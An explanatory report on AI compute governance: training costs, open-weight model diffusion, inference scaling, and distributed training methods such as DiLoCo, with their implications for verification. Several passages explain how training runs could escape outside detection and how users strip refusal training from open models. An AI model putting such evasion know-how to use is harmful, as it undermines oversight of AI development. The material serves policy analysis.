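DeepSeek is the best-known example of a cheap follower, largely because its December 2024 technical report on the model V3 put the cost of training at $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

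The figure covers V3's pre-training and post-training, plus an extra stage that taught it to handle longer texts. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The number became famous a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, but it does not include the additional training that turned V3 into R1.

DeepSeek saved a lot of compute on R1, although Epoch AI thinks many claims about the model's low cost are overstated. Epoch AI's speculative guess is that o1, the OpenAI model that R1 rivalled, took ten times R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

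Building a company like DeepSeek takes far more than $5.6 million. That figure is a better guide to what a government would pay to repeat the final run if it already had DeepSeek's methods, data and staff. The run used 2,048 chips for about eight weeks. If each chip drew as much power as estimated for an H100, together they would draw about 3 megawatts, too little for outsiders to notice easily.

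DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, took more compute than V3 or R1. Epoch AI estimates 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times V3's total and just below the European threshold of 10²⁵. The smaller V4 Flash took 2.5 × 10²⁴, less than V3. V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5 in CAISI's tests, and another speculative estimate puts GPT-5's compute at about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek reached roughly the same level eight months later with about a seventh of the compute.

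V4 Pro was the leading open model only briefly. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. On AISI's longest attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at cyberattacks.

### What this means for verification

As compute requirements fall, a capability first seen in a training run the size of Grok 4's would be achievable with 10²⁴ FLOP after roughly two to three and a half years. An open release can spread the capability much sooner. In January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4 came out, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5. The two models score within a point of each other on Epoch AI's index, well inside the margin of error.

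Inspectors who monitor training might stop the next model, but they cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. AISI notes that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's tests. Better refusals would offer only limited protection. NIST (2026), the agency that includes CAISI, points out that users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

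The risk is already real. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

A government that wants to prevent this has to act before the release. By Epoch AI's estimates, the leading open-weight models of early 2026 took between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP to train, little enough that outsiders would struggle to find the training runs. But the companies that develop these models are well known, and one of them, Z.ai, is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Their own governments could require them to submit a model for testing before they publish its weights. Most of these companies are Chinese, so a US or EU rule could restrict the use of their models within the US or EU but could not stop a release.

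The companies that sell access to strong models would have to restrict distillation, since they have the records of who asked for what. They can close suspicious accounts, hide a model's reasoning, or offer their best models only to selected customers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude, when 4 billion were enough to distil R1. A seller would therefore have to notice a customer collecting far fewer than 100 billion tokens, perhaps through many accounts. Successful restrictions would probably slow followers by raising the compute they need several-fold, but followers could still learn from published research and their own experiments.

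The supply of open models also depends on the choices of a few companies. Meta published its Llama models but offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through its own service. Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed, while Baidu made more of its models open after R1's success. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, open models could quickly fall further behind, even if those companies' research continued at the same pace.

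Restricting open-weight models would sacrifice real benefits. AISI, which also warns about the risks, notes that users can run these models without sending data to the provider, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on a version that nobody can change or withdraw. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including AISI's own. A hospital could analyse patient records on its own computers, and a small company could check its code for weaknesses without showing it to a competitor. Open models also give people an alternative to the few firms that own most of the world's AI compute.

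These benefits are a good reason not to restrict most releases. The case for restriction is strongest when testing has shown that a model is dangerous, because its release cannot be undone. Even then, a delay may be enough. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Waiting another six months to release the weights of a model that is good at cyberattacks would roughly double that time, and the weights could still be released once defenders had fixed the weaknesses the model can find. A delay would do much less to protect against a model that helps with biological weapons, because there may be no similar fix.

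## How heavier use of computation after training changes the picture

Inference-time scaling means getting better answers from a trained model by using more computation on each question. What someone can do with an open-weight model therefore depends partly on how much computation they use to run it. Inference-time scaling lets a small developer make up for a small training run, but only on as many questions as its chips can handle. It also makes a large stock of chips more valuable to a company with millions of customers.

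### Ways to spend more computation on an answer

The simplest way to use more computation after training is to let the model reason for longer. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so a hard problem gets more computation only if the model writes more. Reasoning models do this, checking their steps and going back when they find a mistake.

A user can also run the model many times on the same question and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300, but repetition doesn't help a model that has no chance of solving it. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer, which is easier for an attacker,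 who knows at once whether a break-in has worked, than in biology, where most claims need a laboratory test.

Teams of agents combine both methods. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task in many steps. One agent can divide a large job among several others, which work in parallel and check one another's results.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, by University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), gives an example from the game of Go. The final network of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, about the level of a professional player. When it searched through possible continuations before each move, its rating was 5,185, far above the best humans.

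Language models gain less predictably from extra inference. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. The gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten, though developers keep finding ways to extend them. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

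### Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

Longer reasoning helps only if the model has learned to use it well. Developers teach this through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program checks the answers. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

A modest amount of reinforcement learning can have a large effect. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, an experimental DeepSeek model, scored 10% on the AIME mathematics test before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

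When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training used 90–99% of training compute. By 2025, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Growth that fast has to slow once reasoning training is as large as pre-training, because developers would run out of chips. xAI reportedly reached that point with Grok 4, using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord notes that the extra training does not seem to have improved the model much, although he calls this evidence inconclusive. The first small amount of reinforcement learning may improve a model far more than the training that follows.

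### What a count of training operations leaves out

OpenAI's 2024 models are the standard example of a capability gain that a threshold on training compute would miss. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 48% and the reasoning model o1 scored 77% at its high setting. On the hardest level of the MATH test, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used less than a tenth as much compute for the reasoning training as for GPT-4o's pre-training, though OpenAI has not published the figures. If so, the two models would fall on the same side of almost any threshold. Epoch AI adds that the same amount of extra pre-training would hardly have changed the scores. Part of the gain came from o1 using more computation on each answer, which a training total also leaves out.

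More recently, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's summary of Jared Kaplan's reply to OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of that year was $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic has not said how much of the models' ability comes from reinforcement learning or long reasoning, so the case shows only that a model can be commercially valuable without crossing the threshold. One model above the threshold is enough to bring a developer under California's law, but a new company that kept all its models below 10²⁶ FLOP would not be covered, however good they were.

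Some of the computation that goes into a model is also easy to leave out of the count. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating synthetic text with GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. The EU Act counts such computation, but President Biden's executive order did not. Reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning, can take millions of sample answers to train, and Epoch AI says existing rules ignore this computation. After training, a developer can improve the product by giving the model tools. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes Claude much better at programming without changing its parameters.

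Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference. This assumes that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 5.6 times more training. If it were worth only three times more, the low end of the range he cites, the model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still eight times the European threshold. However, current methods may stop helping before inference has increased 10,000 times.

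He would still keep the thresholds, since the most capable systems will probably be models with large training runs that also use a lot of inference. Regulators could add a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to reason at length, but this would complicate the rules. They could also rely more on tests of what a model can do. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to account for inference. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but California's law has no such option.

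Any test of this kind needs a spending limit. A model that fails when a tester spends $10 on each problem may succeed at $10,000, and the tester has to guess how much a real attacker would spend.

### A few hard questions or millions of users

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. (This ignores the extra work of handling very long texts.) After 5 trillion tokens, running the model has used as much computation as training it did. After 500 trillion tokens, it has used 10²⁶ FLOP. A million agents each writing 50 tokens a second would produce that many tokens in 116 days.

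If an ordinary answer takes 10,000 tokens and a user has the model generate 10,000 times as many for a hard question, that answer takes 100 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training because they must repeatedly fetch parameters and earlier text from memory. If an H100 runs at 10% of its peak speed, it performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and would need about 56 hours for that answer.

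| Hard questions a day | FLOP a day | H100s needed | Power of the site or sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 23 | 0.03 MW |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10²² | 2,300 | 3 MW |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 230,000 | 320 MW |
| 10 million | 2 × 10²⁶ | 23 million | 32,000 MW |

The 290 H100s that could train this model in a hundred days could afterwards answer about 125 hard questions a day. That may be plenty for someone looking for weaknesses in a particular program. A company that offered one hard answer a day to each of ten million customers would need more computing power than that of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Heavy inference therefore spreads capability to small actors with a few important tasks, but favours the largest chip owners when many tasks must be done.

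Ord reaches a similar conclusion about stolen and open-weight models, using an argument he first set out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If running a model is the main expense, free weights save a large business relatively little, and a thief who wants to run a rival service still needs the chips. If a model needs 100 times more inference to reach a given level, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies when it is ready. But a thief who wants help with a weapon needs only a few good answers, and inference scaling increases the number of models that can provide them.

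Ord also expects developers to have less need for very large data centres, because they can spread inference across many sites more easily than training. He concludes that monitoring data centres, checking cloud customers and controlling chip exports would all become less effective. He is probably right about monitoring large sites. Export controls should remain more effective, because an actor with few chips can still handle only a few hard tasks at a time, wherever the chips are.

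So far, demand for inference has added to the large owners' growth. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage is rising faster than the cost of computing falls, so total spending keeps going up. Anthropic alone has signed contracts for future chip capacity that Tom's Hardware estimates at roughly $800 billion, a commitment few companies could make.

Chips are also becoming better suited to agents. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for their 8-bit arithmetic capacity. The first figure accounts for memory and the links between chips, which often limit inference more than arithmetic does. A chip registry that recorded only arithmetic speed would therefore understate how many agents a country or company could run.

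Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions based on efficient open models. If demand for agents outgrows supply, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive to use and ordinary users to move to smaller ones. Large owners of computing power would then still run most frontier inference, while older capabilities would become available to almost anyone.

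### Whether inference stays expensive

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long a capability that depends on heavy inference stays expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) summarises Ord's case and replies to it. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but each use of a model adds a new inference cost. Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so users have to pay for those outputs to get the benefit.

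Ord also thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns. In a chart from OpenAI's announcement of o1, about 100 times more inference raised the score on AIME from around 20% to 80%, while about 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from around 33% to 66%. Since the line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, Ord calculates that matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times (100 × 100) more reinforcement learning.

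Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient choice and that harder tasks need more steps. But it has little confidence in the 10,000-fold figure, because the chart has few data points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes. Better training methods can also make the line steeper. In one experiment, at a much smaller scale than o1, an improved method produced a line more than twice as steep as a common method did.

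Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 did as well with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more each, so the total cost fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, the same range that *The Price of Progress* found for benchmark prices. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

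Epoch AI acknowledges that the fall may slow. Very small models may not be able to act as reliable agents however well developers train them, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on less familiar work.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, attributes part of the apparent rise in inference costs to models now completing larger tasks. An agent that writes a whole program will use more tokens than one that corrects a single line, even if it is just as efficient. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably does not come from increases in inference that would be too expensive to continue.

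Ord's concern about high costs at the frontier is compatible with Epoch AI's evidence that those costs fall later. If a capability first requires 10,000 times the normal amount of inference, and costs fall five- to tenfold a year, offsetting the increase would take four to six years. The expense would delay uses that need many copies, such as replacing a large workforce or running cyberattacks on thousands of targets at once. It would do little to stop a government or criminal group that needed one result and could pay $50,000 immediately.

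### How developers divide their compute

Running models for customers takes more computation every year, but company accounts suggest that developers still spend more on compute for research and training than for serving them.

| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
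| OpenAI, payments to Microsoft in 2025 | 64% | 36% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |

The first row comes from Tom's Hardware's analysis of Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. In that row, free access to Claude makes up the remaining few per cent. Epoch AI compiled the figures for the other Anthropic row and the two Chinese companies. Its Anthropic figures are based on press reports of the company's projections.

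The OpenAI row is the least certain. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, but these payments may cover more than compute, and OpenAI has other suppliers. Epoch AI separately estimated an even split, based on chip use. OpenAI's total research and development budget, $19.18 billion according to TechSpot, also doesn't isolate compute, because it includes salaries.

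At Anthropic, the share of compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later, even though revenue grew 14-fold. The share fell partly because Anthropic did not have enough chips to meet demand, and it could rise again as new capacity arrives.

These figures separate computation by purpose, so the research column includes a lot of inference, such as agents working for the company's own staff, models writing synthetic data, and the attempts models make during reinforcement learning. An inspector therefore could not tell from the accounts how many chips were changing a model's parameters and how many were only running it.

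### Training that consists mostly of inference

In reinforcement learning, copies of the model repeatedly attempt batches of tasks, and a checker scores the attempts. After each batch, a training cluster updates the parameters and sends the new version to the copies. While the copies work on the tasks, their chips do the same thing as chips that serve customers.

Generating attempts usually takes most of the chip time, even though training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one. If chips reach 10% of their peak speed when generating and 40% when training, generation takes 57% of the time. That share rises to 84% if the developer trains on only one in four attempts.

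The copies of a model that generate attempts during reinforcement learning also send little data. An attempt of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kilobytes of text. In ordinary pre-training, machines that hold copies of a 100-billion-parameter model have to combine a correction for every parameter at each step, or about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. The reinforcement learning copies do need new parameters from time to time, but they can continue with a slightly old version while they wait. Limits on network speed between chips therefore restrict reinforcement learning less than pre-training.

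EU law treats the same computation differently depending on how the generated text is used. According to Ord, inference during training counts towards the EU's threshold. If the model in the earlier example generated 500 trillion tokens for reinforcement learning, its developer would have to add 10²⁶ FLOP to the total, but the developer would add nothing if the tokens were for customers. The chips' activity would look much the same in both cases, which is a problem for inference-only verification, the idea of checking that monitored chips only run permitted models and do no training.

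A developer can also use answers that took a lot of computation to train a model that gives equally good answers with much less, then repeat the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. It played 25,000 games against itself using search, learned to predict the moves that search had chosen, and started again with the stronger network. Within 36 hours it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. As of October 2025, Ord knew of no laboratory that had done this successfully with language models, and he lists several ways it could fail. Answers in most fields are harder to check than the result of a game.

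If it did work, the companies with the most chips for inference could improve their models quickly without a new pre-training run. The public might not find out, because the EU's obligations apply only once a company places a model on the European market. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their unreleased systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

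## How one training run can be spread over distant sites

Pre-training is harder to spread over distant sites than reinforcement learning because every site has to help update the same parameters, which normally requires very fast links. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that work over much slower links, with some loss of model quality.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, one coordinator trains a model across several distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many independent parties pool their computers, with no central owner, as volunteers did over the internet to train INTELLECT-1.

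A company that trains a model across five of its own campuses uses the same techniques as a network of volunteers. A verifier can ask the company for its records, but the network may have nobody in charge to ask.

Other researchers use these terms differently. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls the two arrangements "organizational" and "community-driven" decentralisation, and Epoch AI calls both "decentralized". Reports of progress in decentralised training may therefore be about a large company linking its own data centres.

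### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers divide a training run among chips in several ways at once, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes. Tensor parallelism splits up individual matrix multiplications, so the chips must exchange results after every one or two multiplications. Such frequent exchange is practical only over the fastest links, between neighbouring chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the model's layers, and each group passes its results to the next. In data parallelism, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of every batch of text. The copies need to communicate only once per batch.

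A large run combines these methods. The Falcon-180B run used 4,096 chips to hold 64 copies of the model, with 64 chips per copy. The chips that share a copy have to be close together, but different copies can be in different buildings. Data parallelism is therefore the easiest method to stretch over long distances, though each site needs enough chips for at least one copy.

At the end of each batch, every copy has worked out a gradient, which contains a correction for each parameter. The copies average their gradients and all make the same change, so they remain identical. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a site takes 4 seconds to process a batch and 60 seconds to exchange its results over the internet, so its chips are busy only 6% of the time.

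Larger models make this much worse. Epoch AI calculates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second. At 32 bits per parameter, sending the gradient and receiving the average takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about 8 days. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which makes about 235,000 batches. With an exchange of 8 days after each one, the run would take some 5,000 years.

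### Training alone between exchanges

The best-known way to reduce this traffic is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, a family of methods for training on data that stays on many separate devices. It works in a cycle:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for several hundred steps, using its own share of the data.
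3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives the total change it has made.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. An "outer" update applies the average to the shared model, every site receives the result, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and after 500 steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.86 at another. The average change is a fall of 0.12, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.88. DiLoCo's outer update also has momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier cycles. If those cycles also lowered the parameter, the new value may be below 0.88. The momentum matters because simple averaging performed poorly in tests by Douillard and colleagues.

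The main experiment used a small model of 150 million parameters. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, eight copies trained for another 64,000 steps each and exchanged their changes every 500 steps, 128 times in all. The final model had a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same computation and number of steps, but with an exchange at every step, gave a slightly worse 15.30. Using the same computation for eight times as many steps, one after another, gave a better 14.72 but took eight times as long.

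Less frequent exchanges reduce quality, though only slowly. When the copies trained alone for 1,000 steps instead of 50, perplexity rose by 2.9%.

### Smaller exchanges and continuous exchanges

DiLoCo makes exchanges less frequent, and developers can also make each one smaller. Quantisation rounds the numbers so that they take fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest.

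Both lose information, and the same small corrections could be lost every time. Error feedback prevents this by keeping what a site did not send and adding it to the next exchange. Suppose a site can send only whole numbers and wants to raise a parameter by 0.4 in every cycle. Rounding alone would turn each 0.4 into zero, and the parameter would never change. With error feedback, the site sends 0 in the first cycle and keeps the 0.4. In the second cycle it has 0.8, so it sends 1 and records that it has sent 0.2 too much. After five cycles it has sent a total of 2, which equals five increases of 0.4.

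Streaming exchange addresses another weakness of the original DiLoCo, in which the link is idle for hundreds of steps and then has to carry the whole model at once while the chips wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how the streaming version divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The sites continue training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result when it arrives a few steps later. This hardly affects quality as long as the delay is short.

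Applied to Epoch AI's example, these methods shorten the exchanges as follows.

| Method | Number of exchanges | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 235,000 | 8.3 days | 5,300 years |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 470 | 8.3 days | 11 years |
| Also send 4 bits instead of 32 | 470 | 25 hours | 16 months |
| Also send only a quarter of the numbers | 470 | 6 hours | 4 months |

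The last row excludes the data needed to identify which numbers the sites have sent. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) assumes 20 seconds a batch for a model of this kind, so the computing alone would take about 54 days. If the sites alternated between computing and exchanging data, the run would take almost six months. With streaming, they could do both at once and finish in about four months at best.

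The 60-megabit link is also unrealistically slow for this purpose. A site that can train a 671-billion-parameter model has far more expensive equipment than any home and could afford a faster connection. At one gigabit a second, the exchanges would take about a week instead of four months.

The factor of 500 is the least certain part of the calculation, because Douillard and colleagues tested models of at most 400 million parameters. The 2026 experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo used models of up to 9 billion parameters and exchanged each parameter every 24 steps. At that rate, the exchanges in the example would take seven years at 60 megabits a second, or a month at 5 gigabits a second. Large models may need less frequent exchanges. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that longer intervals did less harm to larger models.

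They also simulated the bandwidth needed to train DeepSeek-V3 with the chips busy half the time. Ordinary training needed 324 gigabits a second, and DiLoCo with an exchange every 300 steps needed 1.7. According to Dong and colleagues, major internet providers mostly offer businesses at least 10 gigabits a second.

### The price in quality

Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. This loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates from results by Charles and colleagues that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so the developer would need about 1.5 times as much to get an equally good model. If the trend continued to 10,000 sites, the developer would need about six times as much.

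Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results that makes the calculation easy to check:

L = 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Going from one site to eight raises the model's loss by 2.4%. To make up for this, the model needs 1.28 times as many parameters. Charles and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, and the larger model needs about 1.6 times as much (1.28²). The same calculation for 10,000 sites gives almost nine times as much compute, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of six times. A small difference in the starting figure becomes a large one when extrapolated to so many sites.

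The extrapolation to ten thousand copies goes far beyond the evidence. Charles and colleagues tested at most eight copies of models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, and at most four copies of models with 4 and 10 billion. Douillard and colleagues tried 64 copies of their small model. Each copy trained for the same number of steps, so 64 copies used eight times as much compute as eight, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. A model that small may have had little left to learn, but the result gives no reason to think that thousands of sites would work well.

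The evidence is much more favourable for a handful of sites, and Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 may even be too high. It compares eight sites with a single site using DiLoCo, and the single-site version did slightly better than ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training, eight sites raised the loss by 3.9% in a model of 35 million parameters but by only 1.1% in one of 2.4 billion. That 1.1% is equivalent to needing about 1.25 times the compute. With two sites, the larger models did slightly better than with ordinary training.

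Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale, but the results from their largest models only partly support this. With four sites, the loss was about 0.3% higher than in ordinary training at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters, so the gap may have stopped shrinking. They did not tune the settings separately for the two largest models, which could explain why the gap stayed the same. Still, a 0.3% gap is equivalent to only about 6% more compute, which a company that could not get enough power at one location would gladly accept.

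All these models are small by frontier standards. The 10-billion-parameter model took about 10²² FLOP to train, compared with 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Leading developers may have tested the methods at a larger scale without publishing the results.

### Sites that fail or run at different speeds

In the original DiLoCo, all the sites have to wait for the slowest one, and if one breaks down, the others stop. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes the need to wait.

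Each site trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program called the syncer. When a fragment of the model is due for an exchange, the syncer waits for a minimum number of sites, which can be as low as one, and then waits a little longer for others if this won't delay any site. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text since the last exchange, applies the outer update and sends the fragment back. A site that has been offline copies the current state from another site and rejoins.

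The short wait made a large difference in a test that combined two generations of Google's chips. The slower sites were up to 18% behind the faster ones, and the researchers added further random delays. When the syncer waited for all eight sites, the chips did useful work 84% of the time and the model averaged 54.4 on text tests. When the syncer went ahead with whichever site was ready, the chips lost no time but the score fell to 51.4. With the short wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 55.3.

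Google's main motive for Decoupled DiLoCo was reliability. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In a simulation of such a cluster, ordinary training that could continue with fewer chips did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups of chips. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens under simulated failures, scored about the same with either method.

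At least one of these experiments used real links. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Existing internet connections between data centres can provide that speed.

Decoupled DiLoCo also lets a developer add sites for part of a run. In one experiment, Google's researchers started with four groups of chips and at times added up to twelve more, to imitate capacity that is available only at night. Training took 38% less time without any loss of quality. A company could therefore use older chips and idle capacity in many locations for a single run. An inspector estimating the largest run a company could carry out would have to count those chips too.

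### Companies that already train across sites

Large companies began to train across several data centres before these methods had matured. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, although neither developer has disclosed the distances. Google also split Gemini 2.5's training among several buildings. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI suspects that these were two to four buildings close together, perhaps on one campus. It also reports that Nvidia, in a test, trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

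Microsoft has the most ambitious link between distant sites. In October 2025 it started operating a data centre near Atlanta and connected it by dedicated optical fibre to a sister site in Wisconsin, according to Rough Draft Atlanta (2025). GeekWire puts the distance at roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) and reports that each site houses hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes the network as many sites supporting one training job.

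That describes the network's intended use, which is weaker evidence than a finished model would be. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also gives a more ordinary purpose, moving different kinds of work between sites so that fewer chips are idle. A company could get that benefit without splitting a pre-training run.

The main reason to split a training run across sites is electricity. Epoch AI quotes the head of the largest American power utility, who thought some locations could readily supply one gigawatt but five would "take some work". Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also worry that a single huge customer might go bankrupt and leave them with power lines nobody needs, so they may prefer several smaller customers in different regions. Spare capacity on the American grid is also spread over many places. A study that Epoch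 AI cites found 76 gigawatts of it for data centres willing to reduce their consumption for 22 hours a year.

### A ten-gigawatt run at 23 sites

To test whether distance would be an obstacle, Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run across the eastern United States. The design places data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants with spare capacity and connects them with a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre. (The subtitle of Epoch's article gives a dozen sites, but the plan and the list of plants both have 23.) Together, the data centres would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a hundred days, a hundred times the computation used to train Grok 4.

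The design uses ordinary data parallelism, in which the sites exchange updates after every batch, and relies on very high bandwidth to make up for the distance between them. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion tokens. That makes 1.8 million batches, so each can take at most 4.8 seconds to finish the run in 100 days. Each exchange is meant to take a quarter of a second, which would add at most five days to the run.

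Distance is a minor problem. Light in optical fibre covers 4,800 kilometres in 24 milliseconds, but transmitting the data takes longer. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange sends about 1.1 quadrillion bits between neighbouring sites. This takes 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits a second, which is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

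The weakest assumption is the batch size. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch hardly improves the model's update, and Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from much smaller runs. If the limit were 63 million tokens, the batch size used in DeepSeek-V3's training, each batch would have to take 0.27 seconds, and an exchange would take almost as long as the computing. The run would take nearly twice as long unless the developer overlapped the exchanges with the computing or used a method like DiLoCo.

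A limit on batch size would also constrain training at a single site. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of data movement found that three-month runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would leave chips idle much of the time, wherever they were, because moving data would take longer than the arithmetic. If useful batch sizes grow faster with the amount of training data, as one study suggests, the problem starts only at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The 10-gigawatt run falls between these two figures, so even on one campus it would avoid the problem only if the more optimistic estimate is right.

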